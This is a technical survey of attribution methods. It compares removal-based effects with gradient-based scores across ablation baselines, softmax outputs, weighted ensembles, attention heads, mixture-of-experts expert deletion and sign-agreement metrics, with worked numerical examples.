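Sometimes the code removes the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 small. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output, after the block had already mixed the heads together. The correct method zeroes the slice before the mixing. On a task of copying word sequences, the two methods' scores for all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

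### Unnatural inputs

A removal can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, such as when a grey square covers part of a photograph or an attention head outputs exactly zero. Training did not prepare the model for these states, so part of the measured effect may come from the replacement rather than the loss of what was removed.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two parts deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done when the replacement makes the model treat the input as a different one, or gives later layers contradictory information. To try to keep spoofing as small as possible, their method replaces the component's activation with the same constant a* for every input, chosen to minimise the average loss over the task.

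No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the constant a*. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the constants it might produce, and none of those has a lower loss than a*. The damage that remains under a* is therefore a better estimate of the effect of deletion, although it may still include some spoofing if every constant is slightly misleading.

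Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with the "Mary and John" task. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation did, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resampling. All of these methods remove all the information the component carried about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the increase under zero ablation.

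Their scores have no useful sign, because they measure how far the output moves from the full model's predictions, and no replacement can improve on a perfect match. If the loss instead compares the output with the correct answers, the sign becomes informative, and optimal ablation is a strict test of whether a component helps on a task. If the loss rises even with the constant that minimises it, it must also rise under zero, mean and resample ablation. If it falls, it may still rise under those other methods.

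Unnatural inputs also make the removal effect depend on model behaviour that never appears in ordinary use. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, so x₁ = x₂. The models f = x₁ and h = 2x₂ − x₁ then agree on every realistic input. When both readings are 1, both models output 1. Setting only x₁ to zero lowers f to 0 and raises h to 2, so the removal effect of x₁ is +1 in f and −1 in h.

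Conditional sampling avoids this. Given x₂ = 1, the only plausible value of x₁ is 1, so removing x₁ has no effect in either model. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove a more general result in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. When conditional sampling fills in the missing features, two models' predictions differ by no more than the models' largest difference on realistic inputs. With a fixed baseline, or with values sampled without regard to the other features, the guarantee requires the models to be close on unrealistic inputs too. Covert argues that conditional sampling is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

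However, estimating which values are plausible is difficult and prone to error. The resulting score also reflects the information a feature adds more than how the model uses it. In the sensor example, x₁ scores zero even though model f uses only x₁.

The gradient is computed at the real input, so it doesn't need grey squares or zeroed heads, but it gives very little information about absence. The underlying problem also still partly affects it. The gradient for x₁ is +1 in f and −1 in h, because even a tiny change in x₁ alone breaks the match between the sensors. Lin and colleagues cite work in which researchers modified networks so that the gradients produced whatever attribution map the researchers chose.

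### Five replacements in flood images

Removal is difficult in satellite radar images because the replacement values have a physical meaning. Water usually reflects little of the signal back to the satellite, so it looks dark. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, trained and tested a network that marks water, using about 450 labelled images from eleven floods. They replaced one patch at a time and measured how far the probability of water fell in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. A positive score means the patch supported the prediction, as with R.

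They compared five replacements: the darkest value, the average background value, a value sampled from the patch's surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in random order. In scenes with wide rivers and a lot of water, three of these gave the following signs:

| Replacement | Water patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest value | Mostly positive | Mostly positive |
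| Average background | Positive | Negative |
| Shuffled pixels | Negative | Positive |

The last two rows are exact opposites, even though the network and scenes are the same. The darkest value looks like water, so replacing a patch of land with it creates a false patch of water that contrasts sharply with its surroundings. Replacing a patch of water with the average background value turns it into land. Shuffling a patch keeps its brightness but destroys its arrangement, so it mainly affects edges and narrow channels.

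The signs also varied between scenes. With the average background value as the replacement, water patches scored positive in the wide-river scenes but negative in the scenes with the most water. Schlegel and Hänsch grouped the scenes partly by these same scores, so some of this difference comes from the grouping. The grouping does not account for the sign reversal between replacements within one group.

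A neutral replacement may not exist here. When the researchers tried random noise in a related test, the network labelled the noisy regions as water regardless of what had been there. With only two classes, any replacement is likely to resemble one of them.

### Removing, replacing and improving agents

Absence seems easier to define for a team of AI agents, since an agent can simply be left out. But the alternative to an agent is often a different agent. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared four interventions on teams of language-model agents with separate roles:

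- agent ablation, which leaves the agent out and runs the team again
- imagined removal, in which another language model estimates how the team would do without the agent
- model replacement, which keeps the role but puts a different model in it
- prompt optimisation, which keeps the model but improves its instructions

The teams used four communication structures and worked on crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like game, office work, document research and programming. Most agents ran on GPT-5.4, and the replacement was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Each score is the change in success caused by intervening on an agent, averaged over different combinations of interventions on the other agents. The sign is therefore the reverse of a removal effect's, so a negative ablation score means that the agent helped.

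Ablation lowered success in 91% of cases, counting each agent in each communication structure separately, and never raised it by more than 1.7 percentage points. Model replacement raised success in 46% of cases and prompt optimisation in 61%. Many agents were therefore better than having no agent but no better than a substitute. The replacement effects were small, however, with a median size of 1.2 points, so their signs are less reliable than those of the large ablation effects.

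Which agent mattered most also depended on the intervention. In programming teams without a coordinator, removing the agent that writes the code lowered performance by 62 to 64 points, since no other agent could edit the solution. Improving that agent's instructions raised performance by only 2 or 3 points. Lu and colleagues then compared ways of choosing one agent per team to improve. The average success rate was 48.0% when they chose by the measured effect of prompt optimisation, and 44.2% with a method that chose by removal.

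Imagined removal took little compute but was unreliable. In the crafting game, its predictions disagreed with the real outcome in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the reduced team failed. For document research by agents that did not communicate, it ranked the reduced teams largely in reverse order, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.77, although the true success rates in that task were all low. Using a stronger model as the judge did not reliably help.

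### Choosing the outcome

The same contributor can help with one outcome and hurt another. Lu and colleagues also examined a medical team built on GPT-5-mini, replacing one agent's model at a time with Qwen 3.5. Replacing the specialist slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score on medical ethics questions by 0.06. Replacing the safety reviewer lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08. The accuracy test had only 100 questions, so a change of 0.01 is one question and its sign means little.

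Some outcomes rule out one sign of the removal effect. Huang tested GPT-2 small on simple addition, and it got every problem wrong. No removal can reduce an accuracy of 0%, so no head can have a positive removal effect. On the copying task the model scored 99.5%, so a negative effect can be at most 0.5 percentage points in size. Accuracy also has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere, because a tiny change rarely alters the model's top answer.

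Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can move in either direction on both tasks. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by an average of 0.412 on new copying examples, equivalent to multiplying the correct answer's probability by about 0.66. Taking the logarithm can change the sign of an average effect, though not the sign of the effect on a single prediction. For example, if one probability falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and another rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the average probability rises but the average log-probability falls.

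### Logits and probabilities

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a class's probability depends on every other class's logit too.

Suppose classes A and B start with equal logits, and a feature adds 1 to A's logit and 2 to B's. The removal effect on A's logit is +1. The probability of A is 0.5 without the feature and e/(e + e²) ≈ 0.27 with it, so the removal effect on the probability is about −0.23. The gradients have the same signs. If the feature's level rises from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the slope at 1 is +1 for the logit and about −0.20 for the probability.

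The probability is usually the better guide to what the model will choose. A feature that adds 1 to every logit has a removal effect of +1 on each logit but changes no probability. The difference between two logits also avoids this problem. In the example with A and B, the removal effect on A's logit minus B's is −1.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call a feature like this a "weak positive contributor". To see when it occurs, let ξₖ be the amount the feature adds to the logit of class k, and pₖ the probability of class k without the feature. Adding the feature multiplies the probability of class y by

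exp(ξ_y) / Σₖ pₖ exp(ξₖ).

The probability falls when the numerator is smaller than the denominator, which is a weighted average over all classes. Since class y is itself part of that average, the condition is the same if we average over the other classes only. A feature is therefore a weak positive contributor to y when

1 < exp(ξ_y) < the average of exp(ξₖ) over the other classes,

with each of those classes weighted by its probability given that the answer is not y. The left inequality means that the feature raises y's logit, and the right one means that it raises the others' by more. In the example, 1 < 2.72 < 7.39. Cai and colleagues prove that such a feature always has a negative effect on the probability of y. The proof assumes a perfect way to represent the feature's absence, so it leaves the choice of baseline open.

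With three or more classes, softmax can also make the gradient and the removal effect disagree in sign, even if every logit is linear in the feature. Suppose the feature adds 1 to A's logit, 2 to B's and nothing to C's, and the logits without it are 0, −1.5 and 0. The probability of A is 0.450 without the feature and 0.506 with it, so the removal effect is +0.057, but the gradient at full strength is −0.061. As the feature grows, A's probability first rises as C's falls, then starts to fall because B's logit grows twice as fast as A's. If the outcome is A's logit instead of its probability, both measures are +1.

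Softmax alone can produce only this kind of disagreement. When the logits are linear in the feature's level, the log of each probability is concave, so the probability has at most one peak and the opposite kind cannot occur.

### Negative scores and retraining

A feature with a negative score can still be useful for recognising the class, as an experiment by Cai and colleagues shows. They used remove and retrain, a test in which they scored the pixels of every image for that image's own class, removed the highest-scoring pixels, and trained a new network on what was left. If the scores are good, the new network should perform badly.

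With 90% of the pixels removed and integrated gradients as the scoring method, the new networks reached these accuracies on three sets of images:

| Pixels left | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR10 (small photographs) | STL10 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 97.0% | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 99.0% | 83.9% | 72.0% |

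The pixels that integrated gradients scored highest were the most useful on MNIST, CIFAR10 and STL10. The lowest-scoring pixels were also useful, because they still carried information about the class. Judged by the first two rows, however, integrated gradients did worse than random removal on MNIST and CIFAR10, and about the same on STL10.

The leak arises when classes share features. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a certain stroke appears in every image of class B, in 40% of the images of class A, and nowhere else. The stroke is stronger evidence for B, so it can score positive in B's images and negative in A's. Removing the highest-scoring pixels then erases it from B's images and leaves it in A's. The share of images with the stroke that belong to A rises from 29% to 100%, and the information the stroke carries about class A rises from 0.03 to 0.15 bits. Cai and colleagues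 prove a general version of this result using a first-order approximation.

The sign of the stroke's attribution depends on whether the model can adapt to the altered images. The stroke lowers the original network's confidence in A, but a network trained on those images can use it to recognise A.

One remedy is to remove the pixels with the largest scores regardless of sign. Cai and colleagues tried this while retraining only the last layer of each network. On MNIST, accuracy fell to 11.4%, against 32.9% after random removal, so the leak was gone. On CIFAR10, the remedy did no better than random removal, with accuracy at 19.7% against 19.1%.

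## What happens when the remaining contributors take over the removed weight?

Many systems average their contributors with weights that sum to one, so when one contributor leaves, the others usually take over its weight. The effect of removing it then depends on whether it was better or worse than the rest. The raw gradient does not measure this difference, because it adds weight to one contributor without taking any from the others.

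### Weighted averages

Let an ensemble's output be F = Σwᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the output of member i and the weights wᵢ sum to one. Renormalisation after removing member i turns the output into (F − wᵢfᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ). The removal effect is therefore

R = F − (F − wᵢfᵢ)/(1 − wᵢ) = wᵢ(fᵢ − F)/(1 − wᵢ).

Its sign is the sign of fᵢ − F, so a member raises the average only if its own output is above the average.

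Suppose two members with equal weights score 0.9 and 0.6, giving an average of 0.75. The partial derivative with respect to the weaker member's weight is +0.6, its own score. But removing that member raises the average to 0.9, so its removal effect is 0.75 − 0.9 = −0.15.

The signs differ because the partial derivative lets the weights sum to more than one, while removal keeps their sum fixed. A gradient can also keep the sum fixed. If wᵢ increases by a small amount ε and every weight is then divided by 1 + ε, the output becomes (F + εfᵢ)/(1 + ε), and its slope at ε = 0 is fᵢ − F. For the weaker member, this slope is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15.

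| Measure for the weaker member | Other weights unchanged | Weights rescaled to sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.6 | −0.15 |
| Removal effect | +0.3 | −0.15 |

The two measures agree in sign within each column. The conflict appears only when we compare a gradient from the left column with a removal effect from the right. In the right column they always agree for a weighted average, because R is the fixed-sum gradient multiplied by wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ), which is positive. (They are equal here only because the weight is one half.)

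When the weights must sum to one, the sign of a single partial derivative has no meaning by itself. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) point out in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* that the gradient is then defined only up to a constant added to every component. In the example, subtracting 0.75 from both partial derivatives changes them from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.15 and −0.15. Both pairs give the same prediction for any permitted change in the weights, because one member gains whatever weight the other loses.

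The effect of giving a member more weight also depends on which members lose weight. If three equally weighted members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, moving weight to the middle member lowers the average when the weight comes from the best member and raises it when the weight comes from the worst. Renormalisation takes weight from the other members in proportion to their current weights, which leaves the average unchanged here.

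### Geometric pools

Forecasters sometimes combine probabilities with a weighted geometric mean instead. They raise each expert's probability for an outcome to the power of the expert's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the probabilities of all outcomes sum to one. With two outcomes, this is the same as averaging the experts' log odds.

Suppose two experts with equal weights give outcome A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Their odds are 9 and 1.5, the geometric mean of the odds is √13.5 ≈ 3.67, and the pooled probability is 0.786. If we remove the less confident expert and renormalise, the probability rises to 0.9, so the removal effect is −0.114. If we instead leave the remaining expert's weight at one half, the odds become √9 = 3 and the probability falls to 0.75, so the removal effect is +0.036.

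Failing to renormalise the weights after removing an expert is easier to overlook in a geometric pool than in an ordinary average. The averaged probabilities would no longer sum to one, but a geometric pool rescales its probabilities even if the weights sum to only one half. Leaving the remaining weights unchanged has the same effect as replacing the removed expert with one who considers every outcome equally likely. So the +0.036 comes from comparing the expert's 0.6 with a baseline of 0.5, and the −0.114 from comparing it with the other expert's 0.9.

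The gradients follow the same pattern. The raw partial derivative of the pool's log odds with respect to the less confident expert's weight is ln 1.5 ≈ +0.41. The fixed-sum gradient is this value minus the pool's log odds of 1.30, or about −0.90.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a general formula for small changes in the weights of a geometric pool. If the changes Δwᵢ sum to zero, the log-probability of outcome o changes by approximately

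Σ Δwᵢ vᵢ(o),

where vᵢ(o) is expert i's log-probability for o minus the average of that expert's log-probabilities under the pooled distribution. For outcome A, v is 0.470 for the confident expert and 0.087 for the other. Both are positive, yet moving weight from the confident expert to the other lowers the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.383 per unit of weight.

With only two outcomes, the fixed-sum gradient and the renormalised removal effect always have the same sign. With three or more, their signs can differ, as a variation on an example from Neyman and Roughgarden shows. One expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Each expert has strong evidence against a different outcome, so with equal weights the pool gives the third outcome about 94.6%, far more than either expert does.

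If the expert who doubts the second outcome instead has a weight of 60%, the third outcome's probability falls to 93.3%. Giving that expert still more weight would lower it further, so the fixed-sum gradient is negative. But removing the expert would cut the probability to 49.98%, so the removal effect is about +43 percentage points.

The opposite combination, a positive fixed-sum gradient with a negative removal effect, cannot occur for an outcome's probability in a geometric pool. As with softmax, this is because the log-probability is concave, which Neyman and Roughgarden show for the weights of a pool.

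### Accuracy as the outcome

An ordinary average can produce the same disagreement if the outcome is its accuracy instead of its value. Suppose two equally weighted members predict 1 and 0, and the true value is 0.6. The average is 0.5. If accuracy is minus the squared error, the ensemble scores −0.01.

Shifting weight towards the member that predicts 0 would move the average further below 0.6, so that member's fixed-sum gradient is negative, at −2(0.5 − 0.6)(0 − 0.5) = −0.1. Removing the member would move the average to 1 and lower the score from −0.01 to −0.16, so its removal effect is −0.01 + 0.16 = +0.15. The signs differ because the ensemble scores better with this member than without it, but the member's best weight is 0.4, below its current 0.5.

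To see when this happens, let y be the true value and F′ the ensemble's output after removal and renormalisation. Then

- the fixed-sum gradient is −2(fᵢ − F) × (F − y)
- the removal effect is −2(fᵢ − F) × [the average of F − y and F′ − y] × wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ).

The two methods give opposite signs when the current error and the average of the errors before and after removal have opposite signs. This means that removal moves the ensemble's prediction past the true value and leaves it further away. In the example, the error goes from −0.1 to +0.4, so the average is +0.15.

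A large ensemble rarely overshoots like this, because removing one of 90 equally weighted members moves the average by only 1/89 of that member's distance from it. The fixed-sum gradient and the removal effect should usually agree for such ensembles, unless the average is already very close to the true value.

Members with large errors can still be valuable to an ensemble. In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) compared three models' forecasts, made in November 2021, of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts four weeks later. The models' error scores were 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4. The model with the largest error was the most important of the three to the ensemble, because it predicted too many deaths while the other models in the ensemble predicted too few. In the formulas above, fᵢ − F and F − y have opposite signs for such a model, so giving it more weight would improve the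 ensemble's forecast, at least at first.

*modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that rebuilds a forecasting ensemble without each model in turn. The package reverses the sign of the error scores, so a negative importance means including the model made the ensemble worse.

### Attention

An attention head in a language model computes a weighted average. It gives each position i in the text a score sᵢ, and softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢ that sum to one. The head's output is o = Σαᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the information at position i, called its value.

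Raising one score raises that position's weight and lowers all the others. The derivative of αᵢ with respect to sᵢ is αᵢ(1 − αᵢ), and the derivative of any other weight αⱼ is −αᵢαⱼ. Multiplying these by the values and adding them up gives

∂o/∂sᵢ = αᵢvᵢ − αᵢΣαⱼvⱼ = αᵢ(vᵢ − o).

Softmax keeps the sum of the weights fixed, so the gradient with respect to a position's score is a fixed-sum gradient. Removing the position by setting its score to minus infinity has the effect R = αᵢ(vᵢ − o)/(1 − αᵢ). The gradient and R therefore have the same sign if the final output depends linearly on o, but later nonlinear layers can break this agreement.

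The removal effect is 1/(1 − αᵢ) times the gradient, so it is twice the gradient for a position with half of the attention and 100 times the gradient for one with 99%. A position that dominates the average can have a gradient close to zero because raising its score can barely increase its weight.

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) uses the same formula to explain how training changes attention. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is αᵢ(bᵢ − b̄), where αᵢ is the attention weight, bᵢ measures how strongly the value at position i raises the loss, and b̄ is the attention-weighted average of b. Training lowers the scores of positions with above-average b. A position that reduces the loss can therefore still lose attention if other positions reduce it more, just as the weaker member in the first example would lose weight despite its positive score. *FlexAct* (2026) derives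 the equivalent formula for a softmax router.

### When both measures miss a position

Softmax can also make both measures miss an important position. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we remove either of the first two positions, softmax moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The score gradient is also zero, since vᵢ − o = 0. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both positions.

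The gradient and removal agree here, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. The gradient with respect to the attention *weight* is 1, but it measures the effect of changing that weight alone, which is impossible under softmax because the weights must sum to 1.

Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They prove that if all positions with weights above some threshold contribute equally, their score gradients shrink towards zero as the threshold does. They then looked for approximate cases among the most important 1% of attention weights in seven language models, and found some in every input. Inputs averaged between 65 and 1,200 cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

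Their remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's output unchanged but alters how the backward pass computes gradients:

- It recomputes softmax at a temperature of 2, which makes the attention weights more equal. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. With values of 1, 1 and 0, the quantity αᵢ(vᵢ − o) for the first position rises from 0.005 to 0.031.
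- It treats the divisor that normalises the model's internal state as a constant, so the gradient leaves out the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda described.
- It halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 produces 12 and 15, their product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it counts the input once through each factor.

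Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. GIM scored 2.13 on average. The best rival with results on every task, a version of integrated gradients, scored 1.56, and a plain gradient method scored 0.93. In two of the three available comparisons, GIM also beat a method that replaces the activation on one connection at a time, even though that method measures the effects of real interventions and GIM only estimates them. This fits the idea that changing components one at a time can miss their combined effects.

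Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at separating positive contributions from negative ones, which may explain part of its advantage. On the benchmark's other metric, which uses only the absolute values of the scores, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients.

However, the softmax change probably explains only a small part of the improvement. In a separate test on input words, the smallest Llama model scored 0.69 with full GIM on a set of yes-or-no questions. It scored 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the fixed divisor. Results for other models and tasks varied, but the softmax change usually mattered least.

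GIM also differs from ordinary removal because it estimates what would happen if several attention scores changed together. It assumes that any intervention would change all the interacting scores, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. If only one position is removed and the rest are left alone, the correct effect in Edin and colleagues' example is zero.

### Deleting experts from a language model

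Mixture-of-experts language models have layers made of many small networks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router selects a few experts and combines their outputs using weights. The model still has to store every expert, so developers look for ones they can delete.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, derive the formula for R above for this case, but use only the size of the change. They also show that an expert's weight and the size of its output are not enough to predict the effect of deleting it. Consider three equally weighted experts with outputs of 8, 3 and either 10 or −10:

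| Outputs | Average | R for the expert with output 8 | R for the expert with output 3 | R for the third expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 10 | 7 | +0.5 | −2 | +1.5 |
| 8, 3, −10 | 0.33 | +3.83 | +1.33 | −5.17 |

The expert with output 3 has the same weight and raw partial derivative in both rows, but its removal effect changes sign because the rest of the group has changed. The expert whose deletion changes the output least also changes, from the one with output 8 in the top row to the one with output 3 in the bottom row.

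A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect either, since R is zero for any expert whose output equals the average. Ghosh, Nath and colleagues found a similar gap in a system that coordinates ten separate language models (*Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, 2026). Some of the models the system selected most often had little influence on its selections, as measured by gradient norms, which have no sign.

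In many mixture-of-experts models, the router fills the empty place with the next expert in its ranking. If that expert has output fᵣ and a weight of wᵣ before rescaling, the removal effect becomes

R = [wᵢ(fᵢ − F) − wᵣ(fᵣ − F)] / (1 − wᵢ + wᵣ).

The replacement can reverse the sign of the removal effect. In the earlier example, two members score 0.9 and 0.6. If a member scoring 0.3, with a weight of 0.4, replaces the weaker one, the average falls from 0.75 to 0.633. The weaker member's removal effect is then +0.117 instead of −0.15, because it scores higher than its replacement, though lower than its partner.

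Song and Zheng's method, RAZOR, includes this replacement in its scores. They compared it with REAP, which scores experts by the size of their weighted outputs. After deleting 25% or 50% of the experts from two models, RAZOR's average over nine tasks was 2.12 to 5.59 points higher. At 25% deletion, the two models scored 44.5 and 62.1, close to the original models' 44.8 and 61.6, but at 50% they fell to 40.1 and 58.7.

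A more exact formula for the effect of deleting one expert did not always lead to a better set of experts to delete. Adding the factor 1/(1 − wᵢ) reduced the drift in one model's predictions by 0.6% at 25% deletion and 5.6% at 50%, but increased it in the other by 7.1% and 11.8%. One reason is that the effect of removing several experts is not the sum of their individual effects. In the top row of the table, the experts with outputs 8 and 10 have removal effects of +0.5 and +1.5, which sum to +2, but removing both changes the average from 7 to 3, an effect of +4.

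### When renormalising is the mistake

Renormalisation makes sense only if the weights summed to one before the removal. In some mixture-of-experts models they do not, because the router assigns probabilities to all the experts but uses only the few highest as weights, without rescaling them. The layer then adds the weighted outputs to a signal that bypasses the experts, so the total weight determines how strongly the experts count relative to that signal.

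Suppose the selected experts' weights sum to 0.3, and one expert, with a weight of 0.05, outputs zero. Removing it and rescaling the remaining weights from a total of 0.25 to 1 multiplies the other experts' combined contribution, F, by four. If F is positive, the removed expert appears to have a negative effect of F − 4F = −3F, even though it contributed nothing.

In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by disabling the same half of the experts in each model and comparing four ways of handling the rest. "Frozen" leaves the surviving weights unchanged, and "renormalised" rescales them to sum to one. The other two methods bring in replacement experts, one using the weight rule from training and the other using the router's original probabilities. The table gives perplexity, a measure of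 how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Weights sum to one in training? | Intact | Frozen | Renormalised | Replacements, training rule | Replacements, original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | No | 10.9 | 799 | 16,073 | 233 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 9.0 | 17.2 | 258,622 | 45.2 | 16.6 |
| Granite-3.1-3B | Yes | 7.9 | 113 | 74.0 | 44.3 | 10,302 |
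| Granite-3.1-1B | Yes | 9.2 | 256 | 187 | 73.3 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 8.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 112 |

Renormalising was by far the worst choice for the two models whose weights did not sum to one in training. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it made perplexity about 15,000 times as high as freezing did with the same experts removed. For the other three models, renormalising did about as well as freezing or somewhat better. The worst choice for those models was to use the original probabilities, which makes the weights sum to less than one. Cheng and colleagues had predicted the worst method for each model from its training rule alone.

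They also showed that rescaling can do this damage when no expert is missing. OLMoE normally uses eight experts per token. When they raised this to 16, its perplexity was 10.75 with the original weight rule and 88.76 with renormalised weights.

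## How often do the two kinds of method disagree about input features?

Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how often removal and gradient scores have opposite signs on real inputs. Most comparisons report correlations, the overlap between the methods' top features, or how far the output falls when researchers delete those features. The evidence on signs suggests that raw gradients often disagree with removal, even in simple models. Gradient times difference seems to disagree less often, and the known cases of disagreement involve a large image network and features with only two values.

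### Images and film reviews

Ancona and colleagues compared removal with four gradient-based methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients. Their removal method sets one feature at a time to zero, so its score is R with a zero baseline. They used networks trained on MNIST digits, CIFAR10 photographs and IMDB film reviews, as well as Inception V3, a larger network for ImageNet photographs.

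Their test, Sensitivity-n, checks whether a method's scores predict the effect of removing n features at once. A method passes if, for every set S of n features,

sum of the scores in S = F(x) − F(x with S set to zero).

Removal passes at n = 1 by construction, but no method passes at every n unless the model is linear, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For each of 1,000 inputs, they drew 100 random feature sets of each size and computed the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation. At n = 1, the correlation for gradient scores measures how closely they track the effects of removing single features.

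The shallow network for film reviews behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of the others, so all the methods agreed, as they do on any linear model. In one of the digit networks, gradient times input matched removal more closely than the other gradient-based methods did. This suggests that the slope at the input was close to the average slope over the removal path.

On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of a feature's effect poorly, though Ancona and colleagues give no error rate. One pixel among tens of thousands barely changes the output, so many of these effects may be close to zero. When the researchers covered parts of a photograph with grey squares instead, the attributions highlighted the main subject only with the larger squares.

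The correlation between the two methods' scores is also an imperfect guide to whether their signs agree. Suppose three features have removal effects of 1, 2 and 3. If their gradient scores are −3, −2 and −1, the correlation is 1 even though the two methods give every feature opposite signs. Gradient scores of 3, 2 and 1 would match the removal effects in sign for all three features, with a correlation of −1.

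### Simulations with known effects

The formula that Koenen and Wright used, Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, is simple enough to count the sign disagreements exactly. X₁ and X₂ follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2. X₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and X₄ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. For a network that had learned the formula perfectly, the following shares of cases would have the opposite sign to R:

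| Feature | Raw gradient, zero baseline | Raw gradient, average baseline | Gradient times difference, zero baseline | Gradient times difference, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| X₂ | 2% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| X₃ | 33% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| X₄ | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Raw gradients disagree with removal in up to 60% of cases, even though three of the four effects are straight lines. The disagreement rate for X₂ rises from 2% to 50% when the baseline changes from zero to the average, although the model stays the same. Gradient times difference disagrees with removal only for X₃, when X₃ lies between −0.5 and 0. As X₃ moves from its average of 0.5 into this range, its squared term falls to zero and then starts to rise again, which is the dip described earlier.

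Koenen and Wright also tested networks trained on formulas with 12 features whose effects add up. They trained 200 networks for each setting and correlated each feature's scores with its true contributions over 1,000 test cases. In an additive formula, a feature's true contribution differs from its removal effect only by a constant, which does not affect the correlation. The results therefore also indicate how well each method's scores would correlate with R in a network that had learned the formula.

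For numerical features, the correlations for raw gradients varied widely around zero. This is expected for linear effects, because the true gradient is the same in every case and any variation comes from errors in the network's fit. Gradient times input did well on linear effects, but its correlations were only moderate, and less stable, on nonlinear ones. Methods that used the average as a baseline, including a version of integrated gradients, had high correlations throughout.

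Raw gradients had strongly negative correlations for binary features. Koenen and Wright suggest that the networks' outputs behave unusually around 0 and 1. The training data contain no values between 0 and 1 for these features, so the data do not determine the slope at either point.

Gradient times input was also negatively correlated with the true effects of binary features when those effects were weak, which is evidence of a real sign disagreement. The score is always zero when the feature is 0, so a negative correlation means the average gradient at 1 has the opposite sign to the true effect. The output must therefore have a peak or a dip between 0 and 1. The problem disappeared for categorical features when each category had its own 0-or-1 input.

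Raw gradients were much better at showing whether a feature mattered at all. In a test with 10 relevant and 10 irrelevant features, they separated the two groups almost perfectly for linear and categorical effects. Gradient times input did worse, partly because its score shrinks towards zero when an important feature's value is near zero.

These simulations had no interactions or correlated features, and the networks were small, so the results may not carry over to other models.

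### A measure of sign agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed a measure that does use signs, partly because most of the data scientists they interviewed counted opposite signs as a disagreement. For two methods, take the k features to which each gives the largest scores, ignoring sign. Then

sign agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists with the same sign) / k.

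Low sign agreement does not necessarily mean that any signs conflict. With k = 5, sign agreement is 0.4 if the two lists share only two features and their signs match, but it is also 0.4 if the lists share all five features and three have opposite signs. To tell these cases apart, we can subtract sign agreement from feature agreement, which is the share of the top k that appears in both lists. The result is 0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. When k includes every feature, feature agreement is always 1, and sign agreement is the share of features with matching signs.

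*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) also counts matching signs only among shared top features, so its measure has the same ambiguity.

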